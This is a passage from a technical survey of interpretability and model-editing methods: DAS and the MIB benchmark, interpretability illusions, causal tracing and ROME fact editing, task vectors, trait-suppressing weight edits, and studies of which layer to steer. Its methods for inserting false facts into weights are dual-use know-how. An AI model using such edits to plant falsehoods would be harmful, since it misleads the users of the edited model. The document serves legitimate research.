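The variable track starts from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. For 17 + 25, a model might add the units, record whether to carry a one, and use that to work out the tens. If some part of an activation holds the carry, replacing it with the same part from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. A hypothesis in this form predicts a specific answer for every pair of prompts.

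Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, learns which part to swap. It rotates the activation into new coordinates, replaces the first k of them with their values from the other prompt, and rotates back:

h′ = h + PPᵀ(h* − h)

Here h is the activation on the original prompt, h* is the activation on the other prompt, and the k columns of P are the directions whose coordinates the method swaps. Training adjusts P to make the predicted answer more likely and keeps the model's weights fixed.

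For a single direction, suppose h = (5, 0), h* = (0, 5) and P = (0.6, 0.8). The readings of h and h* along P are 3 and 4, so the swap adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) to h and gives (5.6, 0.8). The new reading is 4, the same as on the other prompt. The reading along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), stays at 4.

Predicting an answer is a useful test only if rival hypotheses predict different answers. In one multiple-choice question, the options are labelled A to D and the correct answer is D. In its counterfactual, the labels are E, Z, F and L, and the correct answer is the third option, F. If the part of the activation swapped in from the counterfactual holds the answer's position, the model should output C, the third label in the original question, but if it holds the letter itself, the model should output F. Swapping the whole activation carries over both the position and the letter, so it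 can't separate them.

### SAE features against single neurons

MIB compares DAS with methods that choose from a fixed list of objects. The list can contain the vector's coordinates (which MIB calls neurons), its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or SAE features. In each case, MIB trains a mask to select which entries to swap, using the same predictions that train DAS. The table gives the percentage of swaps in Llama that had the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

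| Method | Position, multiple choice | Position, ARC easy | Continent of a city | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

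DAS had the highest average on nearly every variable. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because DAS is the only method that uses the hypothesis to construct its directions, while the others use it only to choose from a list. They treat the DAS score as a target for unsupervised methods.

SAE features did no better than neurons, and often worse. Poor feature selection is a less likely explanation here than in AxBench, because the mask chose features for their effect on the answer. The researchers also added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that it couldn't lower the score. The problem wasn't limited to small datasets, since the gap was wider on ARC, with over 2,000 training questions, than on the multiple-choice task, with 110. But MIB tests variables such as an option's position, for which an SAE may not learn a separate feature, so the result doesn't show that SAE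 features are equally poor for topics such as baseball.

No method convincingly found the carried one. The Gemma results were at chance, and Llama's were only slightly encouraging. The models may add numbers in some other way, or they may store the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

The only team to enter the BlackboxNLP variable track tried to address the second possibility by adding non-linear functions to DAS. The simpler version passes the features through a function that flattens large values, and the more complex one also adds a small neural network during training. On RAVEL, the simpler version raised Llama's average score from 75 to 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages. The more complex version did about the same. Gains on the multiple-choice task were at most 4 points, and on arithmetic the simpler version scored 53 and ordinary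 DAS scored 54. Arad and colleagues describe significant gains across tasks, but only the gains on RAVEL are clear.

### Subspaces that work through a dormant pathway

DAS looks for a swap that changes the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a swap can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use the direction being swapped. This can happen when DAS learns a direction halfway between a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The disconnected direction differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The dormant direction can affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.

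Suppose the activation is (0, 0) on the original prompt and (4, 0) on the other, and the output depends only on the second coordinate. Swapping the whole activation doesn't change the output, because the second coordinate is 0 on both prompts. But suppose we swap only the component along (0.71, 0.71). This component is 0 on the original prompt and 2.83 on the other, so the activation becomes (2, 2) and the output rises by 2. The difference in the first coordinate has changed the second to a value that neither prompt produces.

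Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common inside feed-forward blocks. A block has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so its output matrix maps many directions among the neurons to zero. In the indirect-object task, they used DAS to find a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, in a block that earlier work had found almost irrelevant. Swapping activations along that direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while swapping all of the block's neurons slightly raised it. They also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments supported, and they consider the stream less prone to the problem. This is somewhat reassuring for MIB, which applies DAS to the residual stream in most tasks and to attention heads in the rest.

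In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the definition. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it, so a test based on it may reject findings that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Several contributors to the reply helped develop DAS, and they credit the criticism with moving the field forward.

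The two sides disagree about what to call such an effect, but its size can be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned swap with swapping the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, swapping along the remaining direction, (0.71, −0.71), gives (2, −2) and lowers the output by 2, which cancels the first effect.

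On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz applied DAS to the last state before the output. Swapping that entire state has the same effect as replacing the prompt, but swapping only along the direction DAS learned had three times that effect. The standard training loss keeps rewarding a larger change. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt instead, most of the excess disappeared. Inside six small models, they found 4,630 places where swapping the whole state had no clear effect of the expected sign. At 4,300 of them, swapping along the direction standard DAS learned did have such an effect.

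Tanyel and Ayvaz did not rerun MIB, which scores how often the answer is right. That score can hide a difference in effect size, but doesn't always. At over half of the locations in the models where DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, it also produced the intended answer significantly more often. But DAS has a legitimate reason to beat the whole-vector swap in MIB, because many of the tests require other variables to stay the same. It is unclear from the benchmark's results how much of DAS's lead comes from this and how much from its larger effects.

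Someone who only wants to change the model's answer may not mind if steering works through a dormant pathway. It matters if they take the success as evidence of where the model normally does the computation, or expect that removing the steering direction will stop the behaviour.

### Mappings that can fit any hypothesis

DAS can only rotate an activation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider mappings without that limit. They prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently powerful mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a match would provide no evidence about how the network works.

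A flexible enough mapping could act as a lookup table. If a model has a different activation for every addition problem, the mapping could assign each activation new coordinates, one of which holds the carry. After the swap, it could convert the result back into whichever activation produces the predicted answer. The intervention would succeed even if the model never computed a carry, because the mapping would compute it instead. A powerful probe can also compute a feature that the model itself doesn't.

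Most researchers respond by allowing only linear mappings, but this relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which may not hold for every variable. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against the quality of the match. Arad and colleagues raise the same concern about the non-linear entries in the competition, and say more checks are needed to show that the variables are in the model and not supplied by the mapping. Testing on new prompts, as MIB does, would expose a mapping that had memorised its training examples, but not one that had learned a general rule for computing the variable.

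Linearity doesn't fully remove the concern either. CausalGym, an earlier benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks by Arora and colleagues (2024), found that DAS had an effect even in untrained models. Arora and colleagues therefore also trained each method on arbitrary labels and subtracted the resulting score. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that, after this correction, the typical advantage of DAS over swapping the whole state remained in only the two smallest of nine models.

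## Editing facts in the weights

Most of the interventions described so far change activations, but correcting an outdated fact permanently means changing the weights. A researcher who wants to change only a few weights has to choose which ones. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, chose them by tracing where a model recalls facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, later found that tracing gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

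### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researcher records its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle", which obscures which building the prompt is about. In the third run, the researcher adds the same noise but restores one activation to its clean value, and the later layers compute from it. The score is how much restoring that activation raises the probability of "Seattle".

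This is a form of patching. Unlike ablation, it shows whether an activation carries enough information to restore the answer in a corrupted run.

Meng and colleagues averaged the scores over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

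They also restored states in the lowest layers while holding the feed-forward blocks at their noisy outputs, and restoring them no longer had an effect. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts at the last token of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues treat a feed-forward block's second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W so that one key returns a new value.

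To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researcher computes its key k\* by averaging the neuron activations over 50 random texts that end with its name. A gradient search then finds a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block produced it. The search penalises changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a", which helps preserve what else the model associates with the subject. The weights stay fixed until the last step, which applies a formula:

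Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the new value and the one the block currently returns.
- C records which directions the keys of ordinary text use most, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to those directions.
- The denominator scales the change so that k\* returns exactly v\*.

For any other key k, the block's output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. Like activation steering, ROME therefore adds a fixed vector to the stream, but its strength depends on how well the current key matches the subject's.

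In an invented example, W leaves every key unchanged, k\* is (1, 1), and the new value is (1, 3). Other keys use the first coordinate much more than the second, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Key | Output before | After the edit | After the same edit without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| (1, 0), a common direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (1, 1) |
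| (0, 1), a rare direction | (0, 1) | (0, 2.8) | (0, 2) |

Both edits store the new value. Including C shields the common direction but disturbs the rare one more.

### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested single edits on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record contains a false statement to insert, rewordings of it, and prompts about similar subjects. The first two columns of the table show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. The figure for similar subjects shows how often the true answer remained more probable.

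| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Changing the weights of selected neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| MEND (a trained network that predicts the edit) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

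ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. But an edit counts as a success if the false answer is even slightly more probable than the true one. With ROME, the false answer's probability exceeded the true one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited statement and 62.7 on rewordings, so the edit carried over to rewordings less completely than a reader might assume from the 96.4% success rate.

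ROME also changes a fact in only one direction. According to Meng and colleagues, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. An edited model may invent further details. After the researchers inserted the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

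When they repeated the edits at different tokens and layers, the edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where average tracing scores had also been high. They took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

### Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit

That comparison used averages over many facts, so Hase and colleagues repeated it fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, and traced each one through the feed-forward blocks by adding noise and then restoring five adjacent layers at a time. They scored each restoration by the share of the lost probability it recovered. In their Space Needle example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of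 nine layers and measured the increase in that answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for ROME and its successor MEMIT, but edits within that range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

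These two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the choice of layer may mostly separate the last layer from the rest, with little variation left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested five versions of the task, which they illustrate with "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

| Task | Goal of the edit |
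|---|---|
| Error injection | Raise the probability of a false answer, "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Raise the probability of the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Raise the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact forcing | Raise the probability of "Spain" when the subject is noisy |

They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT, which spreads its update over several layers, and with fine-tuning of one or five layers, which limited how much each weight could change. The layer alone now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest when fine-tuning was used for fact forcing, a task that uses the same noisy input as tracing. The main finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and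 when they located facts by zeroing activations instead.

Tracing measures where information about a fact passes through the activations, whereas ROME changes weights. Many blocks can write to the residual stream before the model answers, so editing a block that tracing did not identify can still change the answer. For example, if only the second of a model's three feed-forward blocks contributes to the logit of "Seattle", raising it by 4, tracing would point to that block's output. But changing the third block so that it adds 6 to the logit of "Paris" in response to the Space Needle's key would also change the answer. Making the third block subtract 4 from the logit of "Seattle" would cancel the second block's contribution, although the second block's weights would still contain the fact.

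Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. This puzzles them because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

Tracing still helped show that feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token are important, and on average ROME works better there than at other tokens. The negative result concerns the choice of layer and covers short English prompts in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

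*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes that ROME's successors, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, also rely on causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL at a software toolkit's default layer, without repeating the tracing. If the findings of Hase and colleagues extend to moral judgements, tracing each judgement first would have made little difference.

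### Fine-tuning a chosen subset of weights

Targeted optimization trains only the weights in a mask. It minimizes the target loss plus λ times the preservation loss, so a larger λ puts more emphasis on keeping other behaviour the same. Suppose that changing a weight by d gives a target loss of (1 − d)² and a preservation loss of d². The total is lowest at d = 1/(1 + λ), so training makes half of the intended change when λ is 1 and a quarter when λ is 3. A second weight that affected only the target could make up the difference, but only if the mask included it.

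The CounterFact results show a similar trade-off, since capping each weight's change protected similar subjects but made the edit carry over to fewer rewordings.

The mask can cover anything from whole layers to single neurons. Zhang and colleagues describe LANDeRMT, a translation method by Zhu and colleagues (2024), which first finds the layers relevant to a language pair. It then scores the neurons in those layers by their relevance to the languages and trains only the highest-scoring ones.

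### Task vectors

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned and original weights. Adding several task vectors to the original weights can produce one model that handles all the tasks, and subtracting one can remove a behaviour such as writing toxic text. The edited model is the same size as the original and takes no more compute to run.

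Adding task vectors changes the weights by exactly their sum, but their effects on behaviour add only approximately. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1. One task vector raises the first weight by 1, and another raises the second by 1. For an input of 1, either vector alone raises the output from 1 to 2. If their effects added, using both would give 3, but it gives 2 × 2 = 4. With changes of 0.1 instead of 1, the output is 1.21, much closer to the expected 1.2. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that combined task vectors can interact in ways a linear model doesn't predict, and that addition works best when the vectors occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces.

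*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) builds task vectors using masks that restrict which weights fine-tuning may change. Its subtraction test measures how far accuracy on the unwanted task falls while the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on a control task.

The same arithmetic can steer personality. *Personality Vector* (2025) fine-tunes models to show particular traits and tests whether the resulting vectors transfer to models that imitate characters, for instance to make an imitation of Beethoven more extroverted.

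### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Ordinary task vectors require a fine-tuned model for every trait. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, instead start from an activation steering vector, scale it to length 1 to get s, and write it into the output matrix of an attention block:

W′ = W + α s rᵀ

The vector r is the sum of the input directions that W amplifies, each multiplied by how strongly W amplifies it and given the sign that matches the average input on the example texts. For an input x, the edit adds α(r·x)s to the block's output, so the strength of the push depends on the input. If W has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and the average input is (2, −1), then r is (3, −1). With α = 1, the average input receives a push of 7 towards the trait, while the input (0, 2) receives a push of 2 away from it.

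Perin and colleagues tested whether the edits could suppress three traits in Llama-3.1-8B under prompts designed to elicit them. A language model graded each trait, with lower scores meaning less of it. The last two columns show the results of combining all three edits.

| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Hallucination, edits combined | School maths, edits combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
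| None | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | – | 77.1% |
| Activation steering | 58.7 | 79.1 | 53.7 | 56.2 | 55.0% |
| Ordinary task vectors | 8.6 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 32.9% |
| Training-free weight edit | 0.5 | 1.9 | 14.6 | 1.5 | 79.2% |

The ordinary task vectors illustrate the problem with adding weights. Each one alone lowered the mathematics score by at most about 1.5 points, but all three together lowered it by 44. Combining them also made them less effective at suppressing hallucination.

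The hallucination score may be low partly because the model stopped following prompts that encouraged it to make things up. On TruthfulQA, the same kind of edit raised accuracy only from 37.6% to 39.2%.

In another test, on strengthening traits, Perin and colleagues used the same layer and range of strengths for both methods, and the weight edit still had a better trade-off than activation steering. They suggest that the advantage comes from putting the intervention in the weights, but adding α(r·x)s to the block's output during each run would have exactly the same effect. The advantage more likely comes from the edit adjusting its strength to the input, while the steering they compared it with always adds the same vector.

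### Persistence, reversal and access

| | Change to activations | Change to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ends when the researcher stops applying it | Lasts until someone reverses it |
| Selective use | Possible for one request or one token | Applies to everyone who uses that copy |
| Access needed | Activations while the model runs | Stored weights, plus gradients for masked fine-tuning |
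| Running the model | Requires extra code | Works as before if the architecture is unchanged |

A weight edit is easy to reverse with a saved copy of the original weights. Subtracting the edit also works if it was the only one. After several edits to the same matrix, subtracting an early one can spoil a later one, because ROME calculates each update from the current matrix. If the early update changed the output for the later fact's key, subtracting it undoes that change, and the key no longer returns the intended value.

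Edits can also leave a detectable trace. Every row of a ROME update is a multiple of the same vector, which changes how similar the rows of the edited matrix are. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this change in similarity to identify the edited layer.

### Decomposing weights into interpretable parts

ROME calculates a change to a weight matrix without identifying what the matrix's existing parts do. Parameter decomposition is meant to find those parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits the weights of small models into a sum of vectors, only a few of which matter for any given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) develops the approach further and applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

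They write each matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + a small remainder

Each part has the same form as a ROME update. The vector v determines which inputs the part responds to, and u determines what it adds to the output. Training optimizes for a split in which each token needs as few parts as possible and ablating any combination of the other parts leaves the model's predictions nearly unchanged.

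The training procedure tests combinations of parts because two parts might cancel each other, in which case ablating both would do no harm but ablating only one would. To catch such cases, it searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary parts whose ablation does the most damage.

The finished decomposition has about 10,000 active parts, and the model needs 205 of them on average to process a token. In the attention layers, a part typically spans several heads. The decomposition is only approximate. When run with only the parts marked as necessary, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts that drastically changed the output when ablated.

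Bushnaq and colleagues edited one part by hand. This part is active where the model is about to complete an emoticon, such as after a colon. They changed its u vector to favour the letter "o", without training on any examples, and the model became more likely to write "o" there.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the same matrix, using a target loss and a preservation loss. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favourable case, since the model seemed to have only a few parts devoted to emoticons. They see more promise for manual edits where labelled examples are hard to get.

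## How the cases compare

Researchers find and change each kind of object differently, and each has its own typical side effects:

| Object | How researchers find candidates | Data or training | Possible changes | Does the change persist? | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Rank neurons by activity, or fit a sparse classifier | Sample texts for each category | Zero, scale or fix its activation; edit its weights | Only after a weight edit | Disrupts other concepts the neuron carries |
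| Attention head | Rank heads by probe accuracy, or patch each one | Labelled examples or pairs of prompts | Zero or shift its output; redirect its attention | Only if built into the weights | More evasive answers |
| Direction | Subtract average activations on contrasting texts | Contrasting examples, but no training | Add, remove or cap it | Only if written into the weights | Loss of capability that grows with strength |
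| SAE feature | Search the SAE's list by label or activity | A trained SAE, and often labelled examples | Scale or clamp it; add its decoder vector | No | Answers that ignore the instruction |
| Circuit | Score every connection with gradients | Pairs of normal and counterfactual prompts | Cut connections | Only while the modified model runs | Slower running |
| Learned subspace | Train a rotation to fit a hypothesis | Pairs of prompts with predicted answers | Swap in values from another prompt | No | Effects through a normally dormant pathway |
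| Weights | Trace facts, or reuse a layer that worked before | One statement per edit, or a training set | Insert a new value; fine-tune a subset; add a task vector | Yes | Changed answers about similar subjects |

These side effects come from experiments on different behaviours, so they don't show which object works best. AxBench and MIB compare several objects on the same tests, but only in English.

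### Steering the output language in different ways

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares neurons, residual-stream directions and SAE features on a single task, getting a model to answer in a chosen language. It has 70 open-ended questions, each in 32 languages, and native speakers corrected the machine translations. For each target language, the model answers every question in every language, giving 70 × 32 = 2,240 answers.

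A classifier measures the share of answers in the target language. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for relevance and coherence, regardless of its language. The final score is the harmonic mean of the language share and the average rating, with the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = 2 × language × relevance / (language + relevance)

When the researchers steered Llama towards Arabic with neurons, 92.9% of its answers were in Arabic and their relevance was 66.0%, so the score was 77.2%.

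If a method does nothing and the model always answers in the language of the question, the model still gets about 3% for language, because one question in 32 is already in the target language. Even with a relevance of 95%, its final score is only about 6%.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. The table gives average scores over the 32 languages:

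| Method | Data | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | None | 67.7% | 90.2% |
| Instruction in the target language | None | 67.3% | 88.9% |
| Difference between average activations | 10 million tokens per language | 84.5% | 83.1% |
| Language-specific neurons | 10 million tokens per language | 80.1% | 84.2% |
| Probe's weights | 100,000 examples per class | 48.6% | 15.0% |
| Difference between average SAE features | 10 million tokens per language, and a trained SAE | 42.3% | – |
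| Linear discriminant analysis | 100,000 tokens per language | 23.6% | 11.1% |
| Principal components | 500,000 tokens per language | 15.1% | 7.1% |

The entropy method of Tang and colleagues selects the neurons. Linear discriminant analysis starts with a difference between averages, then reweights it to best separate the target language from the others. The principal-components method strengthens the part of an activation along the 20 directions in which the target language's activations vary most. In Aya, this method scores close to the 6% achieved with no intervention.

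The researchers' conclusion that the difference between averages consistently outperforms the other methods holds only for Llama. In Aya, both written instructions did better, and the neurons did slightly better.

Llama's poor results with instructions may partly reflect the prompt, since the researchers tested only a short instruction added to the question. When told to respond in English, Llama did so only 3.7% of the time, barely more than the 3.1% of questions that were already in English. The same instruction worked 89.1% of the time with Aya.

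Steering also did worse than prompting in several languages that have little digital text. In Llama, the better of the two instructions scored higher than steering with the difference between averages in Tibetan, Maltese, Swahili, Georgian, Kazakh and Slovak. In Maltese, the instruction scored 68.7% and steering scored 15.6%.

In Llama, Danish, Norwegian and Romanian account for about half of the gap between steering with neurons and steering with the difference between averages. When steered towards Danish, the model wrote in Danish only 38.2% of the time with neurons, compared with 92.8% with the difference between averages. The answers were still relevant, so the model was probably writing in another language. This may be because related languages share many of these neurons.

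The methods differ in more than the object they target. Steering with the direction changes one layer, while steering with neurons changes many and worked best when the researchers also zeroed the neurons of other languages. SAE steering was possible only in the five layers with public SAEs. The researchers report that it worked best at a strength of 15 but list a strength of 5 for their main results, so its 42.3% result may be lower than the method can achieve.

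The probe's result is easier to interpret. The probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. At layer 20, adding a probe's weights put 34.0% of Llama's answers in the target language, compared with 83.5% for adding the difference between averages. Both vectors had the same length, so neither the layer nor the strength of the intervention explains the gap.

### The best layers for reading and for steering

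AxBench also found that probes detected concepts well but steered poorly, and Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly helped to choose a layer to edit. A probe might still identify the right layer for a vector built some other way. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in three models that accept text, audio and images.

The researchers trained probes to recognise five emotions from audio or images and measured how well the same probes worked on text. To steer the model, they took the difference between average activations on emotional and neutral examples. They removed from this difference the two directions along which the whole dataset varied most, then added the result at one layer at a time, scaled to 12% of the activation's length. A text classifier then measured the emotion in the model's answers.

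| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading (depth) | Best layer for steering (depth) | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that layers shouldn't be chosen by probe accuracy, and recommend steering at about 0.5 to 0.75 of the model's depth. The best layers for reading and steering were 7 to 10 layers apart. However, the correlations were all positive, so layers with higher probe accuracy still tended to be somewhat better for steering. The probes also had to transfer from sound or images to text, which is harder than the usual test on more text. An ordinary text probe might be most accurate at a different layer.

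The paper describes steering in Qwen as about 26 times stronger in the middle-to-late layers than at layer 27, the best layer for reading. That figure compares adding the joy direction at four layers, which raised the probability of joy by 0.55, with adding it only at layer 27, which raised it by 0.02. Adding it only at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but the confidence interval for that increase just includes zero. Layer 27 is the last layer, so no later block could respond to the change.

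The evidence for a common steering range is weak. Three randomly chosen layers would fall within a range this narrow about one time in six. In MiniCPM, adding the joy direction at four layers had no clear effect, so its best steering layer is uncertain. In a larger set of Qwen's answers, graded by GPT-5.5, steering clearly increased joy but had very little effect on sadness or anger.

### A readout that predicts steering

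A different readout did predict the best layer in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026). Billa applied vocabulary projection to the residual stream at each layer and counted how often the correct answer was the top-ranked token.

The tasks have one-token answers, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". To steer towards an answer such as "November", Billa subtracted the average activation on prompts without that answer from the average on prompts with it. Billa then added the difference to the activations on prompts without that answer and measured how much the probability of "November" rose.

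Across layers, the correlation between readout accuracy and steering effect ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the model and task. Both tend to increase towards the output, so depth alone could produce a correlation. After Billa controlled for depth in Gemma-2-2B, the pooled correlation was 0.51. Two of the five steering directions rest on very few prompts, three for "dark" and four for "thin".

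In four of the five tasks, steering at the layer with the most accurate readout worked at least 99.7% as well as steering at the best layer. For geography, the readout was most accurate at the last layer, where steering had only 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22. Wang and colleagues also found the last layer of Qwen ineffective.

Billa also used the readout to predict which concepts could be steered at all. Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers, the readout's highest accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both accuracy and steering effect were almost zero. Among concepts with an accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the larger ones. Steering can have little effect even when the readout is fairly accurate. For gender,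 accuracy reached 50%, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to a starting probability of about 0.4, which left less room for an increase.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Both studies are evidence against using trained probes to choose a layer. Billa's trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. A probe can use any direction that separates the examples, whereas vocabulary projection detects only information the model can already turn into the right word. Billa measured steering by the probability of that word.

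In an invented model, the stream has two coordinates. The first is the logit of the answer and starts at 0 on all prompts. The second is 1 on prompts about a concept and −1 on others. A block then adds twice the second coordinate to the first.

| Measurement | Before the block | After the block |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe that reads the second coordinate | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a readout from the logit | 50% | 100% |
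| Change in the logit from adding (0, 1) | +2 | 0 |
| Change in the logit from adding the difference between averages | +4 | +4 |

The probe works equally well before and after the block, but adding its direction after the block does nothing. Before the block, the readout from the logit is at chance, yet steering works because the block carries the change to the logit. If the block ignored the second coordinate, the probe would still be perfect, but steering before the block would fail. Billa's factual tasks looked more like this, since steering at the middle layer had little or no effect on them.

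The studies disagree about where to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa's best layers were 22 to 24 (depths of 0.88 to 0.96), well outside the range that Wang and colleagues recommend. Choosing a layer by vocabulary projection would also have meant steering too late for emotions. In Qwen, the emotion words ranked around 10,000th until layer 22 and rose to the top only at layer 23, but steering worked best at layers 17 to 20.

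The type of task could explain this difference. An intervention near the output can make one word more likely by directly raising its logit, while changing the tone of a whole answer may depend more on how later blocks respond to the intervention. This remains untested because the two studies used different models as well as different tasks.

Results also depend on how researchers set the strength. Wang and colleagues scaled each push to the length of the activation, but CLaS-Bench uses the same vector length for every layer. In Llama, a strength of 1 worked well in early layers, but a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. In Aya, the best setting was layer 4 with a strength of 10. So a layer can look ineffective just because the push there was too weak or too strong.

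The layer where a steering vector is applied may also matter more than its training method in determining which later components carry its effect. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that vectors from three training methods, applied at the same layer, acted through later components that overlapped by about 90%.

### Moving a concept or an answer label

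Steering may change a model's answer without changing its judgement. If a researcher builds a vector from multiple-choice questions where C always means "expected", the vector might strengthen the judgement that a behaviour is expected, or it might just make the model more likely to choose C.

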